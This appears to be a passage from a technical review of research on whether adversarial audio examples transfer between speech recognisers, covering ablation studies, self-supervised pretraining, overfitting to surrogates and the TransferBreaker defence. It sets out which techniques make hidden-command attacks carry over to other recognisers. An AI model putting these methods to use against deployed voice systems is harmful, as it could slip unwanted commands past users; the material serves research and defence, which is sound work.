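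In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) also failed when they tried to fool two recognisers with one recording by attacking them in turn. The recordings they made for Kaldi and then DeepSpeech fooled only DeepSpeech, and the same approach failed between two successive versions of DeepSpeech. Recordings from *CommanderSong*, which had worked on Kaldi, stopped working when Zeng and colleagues changed a single setting for how Kaldi samples its frames. They used this fragility to build a defence that runs several recognisers at once and treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack. It told adversarial recordings from ordinary ones with up to 99.88% accuracy, but that figure depends on transfer staying rare.

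Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, compared two very different designs, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder. They used the masked attack by Qin and colleagues on 100 recordings. They scored the transcripts against both the attacker's sentence and the words actually spoken:

| Recogniser attacked | Surrogate | WER against the attacker's sentence | WER against the spoken words |
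|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | None (direct attack) | 5.1% | 102.4% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | Transformer | 99.5% | 81.2% |
| Transformer | None (direct attack) | 4.0% | 102.6% |
| Transformer | DeepSpeech 2 | 102.3% | 17.9% |

Without any attack, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 10.9% and the Transformer 4.4%. The adversarial examples made on the Transformer ruined DeepSpeech's transcripts but didn't make it output the attacker's sentence. Żelasko and colleagues think the damage was probably due to the size of the perturbations, since the attack on the Transformer started with a far looser limit on the change to each audio sample (0.75, compared with 0.01 for DeepSpeech).

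### Changing one component at a time

In 2022, Abdullah and colleagues published an ablation study to find out which parts of a speech recogniser prevent transfer. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they couldn't tell which parts affected it. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser with the same kinds of parts.

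The recogniser had about 250,000 weights and recognised one-second recordings of the words "one" to "nine". It used MFCC features, produced a letter for every frame, and had a recurrent layer, which carries information from each frame to the next. Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed. The copies averaged 95% accuracy, and their agreement, a measure of how often they gave the same answer, was 92%.

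The attack minimised the size of the change plus the loss for the target word, with no fixed limit on the change. It ran for 500 steps, and they saved the recording every 50 steps, requiring a confidence above 0.99 each time. They made 4,050 adversarial recordings, covering every wrong word for every spoken word, and tried each on the four copies it wasn't designed for. An example transferred only if the other copy also output the attacker's word. They then repeated the experiment with one change at a time, training five new copies for each:

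| Change | Transfer rate | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 42% | 92% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC features | 60% | 94% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent layer | 88% | 91% |
| One label per recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% | – |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% | 87% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% | 86% |
| Images instead of sound | 19% | 92% |

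With up to ten versions saved per attack, the 4,050 recordings probably come from only about 400 separate attacks on five networks. Differences of a few points would mean little, but most gaps in the table are much larger.

The form of the output had the largest effect. This is also the cleanest comparison, because both versions choose among the same nine digit names, so the number of possible answers can't explain the difference. One version makes a single decision, while the other must output several letters correctly. The names average four letters, and if each letter transferred independently 80% of the time, a four-letter word would transfer about 41% of the time, close to the baseline.

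The recurrent layer may reduce transfer for a related reason. It lets early frames influence how the network processes later ones, so a small difference between two copies of the network at the start of a word could grow by the end. Errors spread to later words in a similar way in the Kenansville attack. The ablation study found that replacing the layer raised transfer, but it didn't test this mechanism.

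Abdullah and colleagues suggest that MFCC features help the network learn smoother boundaries by removing fine detail from the sound. Their evidence is indirect: the transfer rate stayed the same with MFCCs however long the attack ran, but without them it fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, apparently because the longer attack overfitted its examples to the surrogate. The layers that replaced the MFCCs also made the network larger, which usually makes transfer harder, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of MFCCs.

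Increasing the vocabulary from 9 to 30 words more than halved the transfer rate. Agreement between the copies also fell by five points, which probably explains a small part of the drop, and chance could explain some of it too. If an example only pushes another copy from the right word to a random wrong one, it hits the attacker's word one time in 8 with nine words, but one time in 29 with thirty. The rate still falls from about 34% to about 16% after subtracting the most that chance could have contributed, so a larger vocabulary does seem to hinder transfer.

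The 19% result for images comes from pictures run through an audio pipeline, so it is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers. Abdullah and colleagues took 128-by-128-pixel pictures of handwritten digits and laid the rows end to end to make a list of 16,384 numbers, about as long as a one-second recording. Pixels that touch vertically in the picture are 128 places apart in the list. The recogniser then computed MFCCs from the list as if it were sound. In a separate test, they found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary MNIST classifier of about the same size transferred every time.

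That 100% is also a special case, since it comes from small networks of the same design on a very easy task. For targeted attacks on larger image networks, Zeng and colleagues cite transfer rates of 40%, 24% and 11%, even though the attacker had prepared the examples on several surrogates at once. The usual contrast between 100% transfer for images and 0% for speech therefore exaggerates the difference.

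### How small failures multiply

The four-word result needs no special explanation. If each word transferred independently at the baseline rate, all four would transfer with a probability of

$$0.42^4 \approx 0.031$$

or about 3% of the time. The measured rate was 4%. Abdullah and colleagues give 15 words as the average length of an English sentence. At 42% per word, a sentence of that length would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Even the 88% reached without a recurrent layer would give only about 15%.

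The calculation assumes that success on one word doesn't affect the next, which the study didn't test. It also counts a transcript as a failure if one word is wrong. For large recognisers, multiplication can't be the whole explanation. If 42% of the attacker's words got through, the WER against the attacker's sentence would be around 58%. Żelasko and colleagues measured about 100% in both directions, so hardly any individual words got through. Something other than sentence length must be preventing single words from transferring between large recognisers.

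### Narrow targets

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) argue in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that the more precisely an attacker specifies the output, the less likely the attack is to transfer. This more general explanation would cover both vocabulary and sentence length. An image attack on CIFAR-10 picks one of ten labels, while a speech attack that picks five words from an English vocabulary of 170,000 chooses among about $10^{26}$ possibilities.

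If this is right, an image attack with a very narrow target should also transfer badly. Olivier and colleagues tested this by trying to control the network's whole ranking of classes. For a photograph of an aeroplane, a three-class attack might aim to rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. They made the examples on a ResNet-18 with PGD and tried them on a ResNet-50, using 256 images and lists of one to ten classes. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on the ResNet-18, even with long lists. The transfer rate was above 30% for a single class but fell close to 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, for long lists.

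The decline is hard to interpret because each score is an average over the places in the list. Suppose the attacker's first choice transferred 30% of the time however long the list was, while the other places never rose above the guessing rate of 10%. The average for ten places would then be 12%. The results therefore show that a detailed ranking doesn't transfer, but not that a longer list makes each place less likely to transfer. The decline may also be partly due to the length of the attacks. They ran for 1,000 steps per class, so an attack on ten places ran ten times as long as an attack on one and may have fit the surrogate too closely.

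For speech, by contrast, Olivier and colleagues made the target output as broad as they could. They used CTC to train five small Conformers (recognisers that combine Transformer and convolutional layers) on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, varying only the random seed. The attack aimed to put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript, and it counted as a success if the output began with "But", whatever followed. It succeeded on the surrogate 96–100% of the time. Across the 20 pairings of surrogate and target model, it transferred 18% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 28%.

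Olivier and colleagues compare this with the zero in the 2020 survey. But the survey used DeepSpeech, so the models differ as well as the targets. Attacking the same five Conformers with whole sentences would have been a better test. The closest substitute is their experiment with two larger CTC recognisers, which they trained from scratch on transcribed speech. Whole-sentence attacks between those two had a word-level success rate of zero in both directions. The runner-up test on DeepSpeech changed the target but kept the model the same, and transfer rose from zero to as much as 40%. Together, these results make it likely that narrow targets are a large part of the problem.

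Olivier and colleagues suggest that an attack transfers only if the two models rely on the same features of the input, and that a more demanding target requires more shared features. Speech is so redundant that people can understand it even after a filter removes most of its frequencies, so two recognisers could learn to transcribe equally well from largely different cues. An attack tuned to one recogniser's cues may then have no effect on the other. Olivier and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say it would be difficult to verify. It would also explain the main exception, recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. These learn to predict the sound itself, which may lead them to pick up many more of the same features.

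### Overfitting to the surrogate

Chen and colleagues argue in their 2021 survey that the failed examples were overfitted, meaning that they depended on peculiarities of one DeepSpeech model and contained only weak traces of the target phrase. They reject the conclusion that speech recognisers are inherently resistant to transfer. If they are right, sturdier examples should transfer.

They tested this with the same basic attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added random noise during the search and confined the change to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz. Each attack hid one of ten everyday commands in a two-second clip of a song. They saved 150 versions over 1,500 steps, kept those that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and tried them on later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service. Five of the ten commands transferred:

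| Command | Fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also fooled 0.2.0 | Also fooled 0.3.0 | Also fooled Microsoft's programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

Chen and colleagues counted an example as successful if the command appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's top five. This lenient rule doesn't explain why their results differ from those of the 2020 survey, where the target phrase was missing even from the top ten. They separately tested Microsoft's public website, which also recognised examples of all five commands, though only 3 of the 69 for "open the website". For the other five commands, they found recordings that produced fragments such as "bluetooth"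 or "to my home".

The experiment shows that a gradient attack on one recogniser can produce a chosen command on another that the attacker knows nothing about. It can't give a general transfer rate, because all the versions of a command come from a single clip. It also doesn't isolate the cause, because Chen and colleagues made several changes from the 2020 tests. They used music instead of speech as the carrier, added noise, limited the frequencies and allowed much larger perturbations. Their SNR was about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had 6% to 41% of the song's energy. Making examples from the same clips with and without the noise and filter, at equal loudness, would test the explanation more directly.

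Overfitting alone also doesn't explain the results well. An overfitted example should work best on the models most like the surrogate, but "Turn off the light" worked 87 times out of 92 on Microsoft's service and never on the later versions of DeepSpeech. The sturdier examples may sound a little like the command, and Microsoft's recogniser may have been better at picking out faint speech. If so, the attack would be more like a quiet voice under music than a small change that only a machine responds to.

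Chen and colleagues also give timing as a reason. CTC accepts any timing of the letters, so an attack can make DeepSpeech output "weather" from about 120 milliseconds of sound, far less than a person needs to say it. Another recogniser is unlikely to find the word in such a short stretch. In their tests, two-second clips worked better than other lengths, and the letters of "weather" were spaced more like synthetic speech in those clips than in four-second ones. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much the spacing contributed to transfer.

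Later researchers have mostly accepted the overfitting explanation. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) suggests that adversarial examples overfit the surrogate's architecture and features, and that this hurts transfer more in speech because recognisers vary more in design than image classifiers. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, also attribute poor transfer to making examples on a single model.

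Olivier and colleagues provide some direct evidence by running the same attack with and without dropout in the surrogate. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step, so a perturbation can't depend too heavily on any one part. Without it, the attack fooled the surrogate sooner but did much worse on other recognisers. We would expect this from overfitting, although they show the comparison for only one recording.

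However, using dropout to prevent overfitting didn't produce transferable examples for recognisers that had learned only from transcribed speech. Larger changes to the audio didn't help either. When Olivier and colleagues lowered the SNR from 30 to 22 dB, word-level success on four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining fell from 6–8% to 1–4%. Chen and colleagues' claim that sturdier examples transfer therefore holds for some commands and recognisers, but not in general.

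Attacks on speech denoisers, which clean up a recording instead of transcribing it, show that a narrow target isn't the only obstacle. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that attacks hidden by masking had almost no effect on other denoisers, or even on other versions of the same one. The tests measured the drop in speech quality, so an attack could succeed without producing a particular output. Attacks prepared on two versions of one denoiser slightly worsened the output of a third, but the speech stayed intelligible. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which audible attacks transferred, so the size of the change may matter here too.

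Untargeted attacks can transfer without making changes that are obvious to listeners. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, resynthesised examples made on a small Whisper model also worked on other Whisper models and on CTC recognisers. The paper presents this as evidence that the examples don't merely overfit the waveform gradients of the model they were made on. In its listening test, participants judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

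Narrow targets and overfitting are compatible explanations. To produce a long target sentence exactly, an attack has to exploit many details of the surrogate, and the more details it exploits, the more likely another model is to lack some of them.

### From small recognisers to large ones

The ablation study used small recognisers because large ones show no measurable differences. If several obstacles can each prevent transfer alone, removing one leaves the transfer rate at zero. Abdullah and colleagues confirmed this with full-size recognisers trained on LibriSpeech and based on wav2letter, which has no recurrent layer. None of the examples transferred, although removing the recurrent layer from the small recogniser had raised transfer to 88%.

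The small models are good evidence of which changes help or hinder transfer when everything else stays the same. They can't show how much each factor matters in a large recogniser, or whether removing several factors at once would make its adversarial examples transfer. The study never combined two changes, and it never varied size alone, although size is its main explanation for the zero transfer at full scale. A nine-word recogniser also has little need to model language, while a large one has learned which words tend to follow others.

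Abdullah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that real recognisers will probably stay resistant, because large vocabularies, long outputs and the other factors also make them useful or accurate. General-purpose recognisers do need large vocabularies and long outputs, but the argument is weaker for the other factors. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 use neither MFCCs nor a recurrent layer, and targeted attacks transfer between many of them, even with long sentences and large networks. The remaining factors therefore aren't enough to prevent transfer.

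Newer work has barely updated the figures for other recognisers. Xie and colleagues (2026) still rely on the 2022 ablation study for the claim that targeted attacks rarely transfer, and they test only untargeted attacks themselves. *TransferBreaker*, from the same year, also leaves out targeted attacks. It notes that a recogniser that kept the correct transcript under every small change would be safe from targeted attacks too. But a recogniser can avoid producing the attacker's sentence and still write nonsense, as DeepSpeech 2 did with the examples made on a Transformer.

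## Where speech attacks do transfer

Targeted adversarial examples transfer much better between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. In this pretraining, a network learns from large amounts of untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of each recording from the sound around them. Developers then fine-tune the network to output text, often with a much smaller set of transcribed recordings.

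wav2vec 2.0 learns in this way, as do HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. All four read the raw waveform, have nearly the same layers, and output letters through CTC. They differ mainly in what they predict during pretraining. HuBERT, for example, predicts which of many groups of similar sounds a hidden part belongs to.

### Aiming for a chosen sentence

Olivier and colleagues used two surrogates at once, a large wav2vec 2.0 and a large HuBERT, and summed their losses. They kept Carlini and Wagner's objective but fixed the perturbation budget instead of shrinking it after each success, because this gave much better transfer. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, long enough to overfit to the surrogates, so they kept the version of the perturbation with the lowest loss on a separate, small Data2Vec model.

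The attack altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings lasting 3 to 7 seconds. Each target was a real sentence of similar length from another part of the collection, such as "What can this mean she said to herself". The SNR averaged 30 dB, so the perturbation had about a thousandth of the speech's energy.

Targeted success here is 1 minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero. A score of 50% means the recogniser transcribed about half the attacker's words, not that it transcribed the full sentence in half the recordings. Untargeted success is the WER against the words actually spoken, capped at 100%.

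| Target recogniser | Pretraining data | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | 960 hours of audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| Three wav2vec 2.0 models and one UniSpeech-SAT | 960 hours of audiobooks | 50.4–55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | 60,000 hours of audiobooks and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
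| wav2vec 2.0, large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining | None | 5.9–7.5% | 63.3–90.6% |

The attack caused many transcription errors on every recogniser, but only those with self-supervised pretraining output many of the attacker's chosen words. The pretraining data also seems to matter. Both surrogates were trained on audiobooks, and the attack scored 50.7% on a large wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks, compared with 19.7% on one of the same size trained on Common Voice. The Common Voice model was also less accurate on ordinary speech, with a WER of 7.7% compared with 2.3%, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

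Language models helped this attack. They favour ordinary sentences, which can obstruct an attack, but here the targets were ordinary sentences, so the language models corrected near misses towards them. Without a language model, success on the six most vulnerable recognisers was 9 to 17 percentage points lower, at 39.5–63.9%.

Louder perturbations usually made attacks more successful on recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, but did not help on those without it. At 22 dB, the success rate rose from 80.9% to 95.5% on the extra-large HuBERT and from 19.7% to 36.1% on the Common Voice model, but hardly changed on the large wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks.

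### Isolating the effect of pretraining

The four resistant recognisers also differ from the others in architecture, so the table alone can't show that pretraining is the cause. Olivier and colleagues therefore trained two wav2vec 2.0 models on 960 hours of transcribed speech without pretraining. They then ran a shorter attack, with one surrogate and 1,000 steps, between these models and the usual pretrained versions. They scored the results by character because weak attacks seldom get whole words right. They estimate that two unrelated sentences score 15–20% on this measure. Several results fall below that range, so the estimate is only a rough guide, but a score under 20% is not evidence that an attack worked.

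The rows below give the surrogate and the columns the target, with the amount of pretraining speech for each. (The published caption reverses rows and columns, which contradicts the table's own heading and the discussion of it.)

| Surrogate | Base, 960 h | Large, 960 h | Large, 60,000 h | Base, none | Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | – | 45% | 29% | 8% | 8% |
| Large, 960 h | 47% | – | 25% | 11% | 11% |
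| Large, 60,000 h | 45% | 37% | – | 7% | 8% |
| Base, none | 3% | 2% | 3% | – | 23% |
| Large, none | 3% | 3% | 2% | 19% | – |

Examples transferred clearly only when both models had self-supervised pretraining. The models without this pretraining have the same layers and output letters as the pretrained ones. They also use neither MFCCs nor a recurrent layer, so removing those two obstacles is not enough for clear transfer.

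The models without pretraining were also rather inaccurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%, which might have explained why attacks transferred poorly to them. Olivier and colleagues checked this with a pretrained base model fine-tuned on only 10 hours of transcribed speech. Its WER was 11.1%, yet examples from the large model with 60,000 hours of pretraining scored 43% on it, compared with 7% on the base model without pretraining. The target's poor accuracy therefore doesn't explain the difference. The surrogate's accuracy did matter, since examples made on the 10-hour model scored only 6% and 13% on the two large pretrained models.

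These single-surrogate attacks were much less successful by word than by character. Most pairs of models scored zero by word, including many that had scored 25–50% by character. Large HuBERT was the best surrogate, with word-level success of 55% on extra-large HuBERT and 39% on large wav2vec 2.0 and Data2Vec models. Much of the success in the main experiment must therefore come from combining two good surrogates and running the attack for longer. The 2022 paper calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of transfer. The 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause", which fits the evidence better.

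### Targeted and untargeted transfer across architectures

Pretraining had already stood out in a broader comparison by Olivier and Raj (2022), *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They attacked seven recognisers: four that combined a recurrent or Transformer model with either CTC or an attention-based decoder, and three versions of wav2vec 2.0.

With full access to the model, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the target sentence every time on the Transformers and wav2vec 2.0, at an SNR of 32 to 40 dB. On the recurrent models it succeeded 91% and 66% of the time, even with much louder perturbations. Untargeted PGD, however, did more damage to the recurrent models than to the Transformers. A single attack is therefore a poor basis for calling one architecture more robust than another.

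Olivier and Raj then tested transfer between selected pairs. A successful attack gives a high figure in the third column below and a low figure in the last.

| Surrogate | Target | Untargeted PGD: WER against the spoken words | Targeted attack: WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, CTC | Recurrent, with decoder (same encoder) | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer, CTC | Recurrent, with decoder | 14.1% | 95.8% |
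| Recurrent, CTC | Transformer, with decoder | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 h | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 h | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | wav2vec 2.0 large | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The two recurrent models share an encoder, which was enough for untargeted examples to ruin the transcripts, but targeted examples transferred few of the attacker's words. Targeted transfer was best between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models, both fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Shared weights aren't essential, though, because examples made on the large wav2vec 2.0, which has its own weights, still carried over a third of the attacker's words to the base model.

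### Private models built on public ones

Many organisations start from a public speech model and fine-tune it privately. Olivier and Raj warned against this practice after attacking a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder that nobody had yet fine-tuned to write text. Their attack needs no transcript. It only pushes the encoder's internal representation $c$ of the altered recording as far as possible from that of the original, by maximising

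$$\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|_2^2$$

At 20 dB, the resulting recordings raised the WER to 82% and 96% on the two recognisers fine-tuned from that encoder. The WER was only 10% on the large wav2vec 2.0 and between 8% and 23% on the recurrent and Transformer models. This attack is untargeted, and its success depended heavily on shared weights.

*TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, tests the same weakness in larger models. Its researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, which has about a billion weights, on roughly 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker knows the public base model completely but never queries the private, fine-tuned version. At an SNR of 27 dB, untargeted examples made on the base models raised the average WER of the private ones from 16.4% to 92.6%.

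Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%.

The paper describes these attacks as nearly as strong as attacks with full access to the private model. The damage is certainly severe, but the main results don't include a direct attack on the undefended private models. When the researchers later discuss white-box attacks, they use the transferred results as a lower limit for those models. The examples also lost some strength in transfer, since they raised the average WER of the base models themselves to 136%. ("Nearly as strong" may still be right, because a direct attack on a fine-tuned model might not reach 136% either.)

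### A defence and its cost

The usual defence, adversarial fine-tuning, trains a model on adversarial examples made against that same model. *TransferBreaker* instead makes half of the examples, chosen at random, against the frozen public model, as this attacker would. It makes the other half using a mixture of the public and private models' gradients, with the private model's weight rising from 5% at the start to 50% by the tenth and last step.

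Training minimises

$$L(f_t(x),y) + \lambda_1 L(f_t(x+\delta),y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

where $f_t$ is the private model and $y$ the correct transcript. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary speech, and the second makes it accurate on altered speech. In the third, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the outputs of the private and public encoders, each a list of $d$ numbers. This term keeps the private model's representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 4 and $\lambda_2$ to 2.5.

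| Fine-tuning method | WER on clean speech | WER on examples from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| *TransferBreaker* | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean speech by 2.5 points and makes training much slower. With the defence, one pass through the Polish data took 5.2 hours for the medium Whisper model, compared with 2.9 hours for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model runs no slower than before.

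The mixed gradients are meant to counter an attacker who knows about the defence and can apply the same training method to other speech, then use the resulting model as a surrogate. Training the Polish medium Whisper only on examples from the public model gave a WER of 22.4% against the simple attack, slightly better than the full method's 24.2%. But it gave 57.6% against the informed attacker, compared with 44.1% for the full method.

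The informed attacker raised the full method's average WER across Polish and Portuguese to 43.1%, only slightly below the 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. An attacker with full access to the private model raised WER to 54.5–61.0%, with almost no difference between the two defences. The full method therefore helps mostly against attackers who use the public model unmodified.

The researchers also tried stronger transfer methods, but none raised the WER by more than 4 points over their own attack. All of these methods add noise to the waveform, so the results may not hold for attacks that alter speech in other ways.

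### Attacks through shared representations

One such attack appears in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, published in June 2026. It runs a recording through a frozen WavLM encoder $E$, adds a change $\delta$ to the resulting features, and turns them back into sound with a vocoder $V$, a network that generates speech from features:

$$x_{adv} = V(E(x)+\delta)$$

The change $\delta$ can be at most a tenth of the size of the features. Over 50 steps, the attack adjusts $\delta$ to make the surrogate, Whisper-small, less likely to output the correct transcript, with a penalty for jitter and high-frequency noise. The aim is to change sound patterns that many recognisers use, rather than individual samples that matter only to the surrogate.

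The attack is untargeted. On LibriSpeech, the recordings gave these word error rates:

| Recogniser | WER under attack |
|---|---|
| Whisper-small (surrogate) | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 42.1% |
| HuBERT, CTC | 39.8% |

Passing speech through an encoder and a vocoder explains little of the damage to Whisper-small. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% on the original recordings. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a WER of 5.47%, so the speech stayed intelligible.

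Adversarial training gave little protection. Four versions of it left Whisper-small with a WER of 67–71% under this attack, compared with 30–39% under the strongest attack that added noise to the waveform. The study didn't use the *TransferBreaker* method, but its results are a reason to test that defence against resynthesised speech.

Jin and colleagues also use WavLM, but to guide an ordinary waveform attack. They choose a recording $x_t$ of the attacker's sentence and add a second loss to the attack:

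$$\mathcal{L}_{AR} = 1 - \cos\left(E(x_{adv}),\,E(x_t)\right)$$

One way to improve transfer is to add a loss to Carlini and Wagner's attack that falls as WavLM's representation of the altered recording becomes more like its representation of the target recording. With DeepSpeech 2 as the surrogate, 29.5% of the examples from the original attack succeeded on Whisper-large-v3, and adding the loss raised this to 60%. WavLM's lower layers worked better than its higher ones, perhaps because they stay closer to the sound.

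Although the attack aims to produce a particular sentence, Jin and colleagues counted it as a success if more than half the characters in the transcript changed. The 60% is therefore an untargeted result, and they leave targeted transfer to future work. The perturbations were also loud, with an SNR of about 8 to 15 dB. They had between 3% and 16% of the energy of the speech, far more than the tenth of a percent in the experiments by Olivier and colleagues.

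### Between CTC models and Whisper

Another study from June 2026 seems to contradict *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. Xie and colleagues attack live speech by predicting what the speaker will say and generating a three-second perturbation from that prediction. They tested whether the attack works on recognisers other than its surrogate. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to as much as 19%, with an average of 11.3% over twelve timing combinations. With perturbations made for HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0's WER averaged 8.4%. Whisper-small's WER, however, stayed between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% without an attack.

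The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT |
| Target of the other type | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | Whisper-small |
| Change to the audio | Whole recording resynthesised | Noise added to three seconds, at 20 dB |
| Method | 50 steps on the actual recording | One pass, before the attacked words are spoken |
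| Highest WER on the surrogate | 75.4% | 35.6% |
| WER on the target of the other type | 39.8% and 42.1% | 4.1–5.3% |

The first difference between the two studies is the direction of transfer. One transferred attacks from Whisper to CTC models and the other from CTC models to Whisper, so both results can be true. Żelasko and colleagues had found a similar imbalance, in which examples made on a Transformer did far more damage to DeepSpeech 2 than examples made on DeepSpeech 2 did to the Transformer.

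Xie and colleagues' attack was also weaker. It had to produce a perturbation without access to the speech it would cover, and even on its own surrogate it did less than half the damage. Their results on HuBERT suggest that an attack's strength on its surrogate affects how well it transfers, since the two settings that worked best on wav2vec 2.0 also transferred best, and the two weakest transferred worst.

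The short window is a less obvious explanation for the result on Whisper. Whisper takes in up to 30 seconds at once, so it could use the clean speech on either side of the window to work out the words inside it, as Xie and colleagues suggest. An attack on the whole recording leaves no clean speech to use. Words outside the window also dilute the overall error rate, but dilution can't account for the result on Whisper, because the median WER inside the window was 0% in every test. On HuBERT it was as high as 56%.

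Transfer also depends on how an attack changes the audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also ran PGD and four other existing attacks on Whisper-small, and most of the five transferred poorly to the CTC models. Four of them added noise to the speech itself and scored worse than the new attack on automatic measures of sound quality, so subtlety doesn't explain their poor transfer. The fifth, from Raina and colleagues, plays a short sound before the speech and relies on Whisper's end-of-transcript marker, which CTC models lack. The new attack more likely transferred because of its WavLM features. WavLM has much the same architecture and pretraining as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which may have given the attack an advantage on those two models.

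Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's architecture is the main obstacle, because four versions of their attack all failed on it. The versions used different surrogates and information about the speech, and one used the same sound for every recording. But they all added three seconds of noise at the same level and relied on a CTC surrogate. Jin and colleagues also started from a CTC model, DeepSpeech 2, and their much louder examples did change Whisper's transcripts. Whisper is therefore not immune to examples from CTC models, though it may well resist short or quiet ones. Running the resynthesis attack with wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate, first on whole recordings and then on three-second windows, would separate the effect of transferring from a CTC model to Whisper from the effect of how much audio is altered.

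### The prediction that recognisers would resist

In their 2022 ablation study, Abdullah and colleagues predicted that real recognisers would continue to resist targeted transfer. Experiments by Olivier, Abdullah and colleagues are the strongest evidence against this prediction. The attacker chose whole sentences, the perturbations were quiet, and the targets were full-size public recognisers with their own weights. Olivier and Raj's transfer from the large wav2vec 2.0 model to the base model is also evidence against it, although fewer of the attacker's chosen words appeared in the output. Their better results between the two base models are weaker evidence, because those models began as the same network.

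The newer studies don't test the prediction. *TransferBreaker* reports only untargeted attacks, and every private model in it shares a base model with the surrogate. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also measures only how many of the speaker's words the recogniser gets wrong, as do Xie and colleagues. Jin and colleagues had a target sentence but didn't score the transcripts against it.

The prediction has therefore failed for recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, especially when the surrogate and target were trained on similar recordings. It still fits the four recognisers without such pretraining that Olivier and colleagues tested, which transcribed fewer than one in twelve of the attacker's words. It may also fit Whisper, which was trained on transcribed speech, but none of these studies reports how often a chosen sentence transfers to it. The prediction is harder to assess for commercial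 services because outsiders usually don't know how the provider trained the model.

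## Reusing an attack method on another architecture or task

An attacker who has the target's weights needs a method that works on the target, not old adversarial examples that transfer to it. But a method usually assumes something about the model it was built for, such as that the recogniser computes a spectrum or that each neuron has only two possible outputs. If the assumption is false for the new model, the attacker has to change the method or give it up.

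### Masking on recognisers that read the waveform

Masking attacks keep the perturbation below the threshold of hearing, which differs by frequency. Recognisers such as DeepSpeech and Kaldi split sound into frequencies before passing it to the network, but some newer ones take the raw waveform. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond $L_p$ clipping*, argue that existing masking attacks can't work on waveform recognisers because they rescale the gradient inside the stage that splits sound into frequencies. In their 2022 ablation study, Abdullah and colleagues make the same point about the attack by Qin and colleagues, and leave hearing-threshold limits out of their own attack so that it can be applied to any recogniser.

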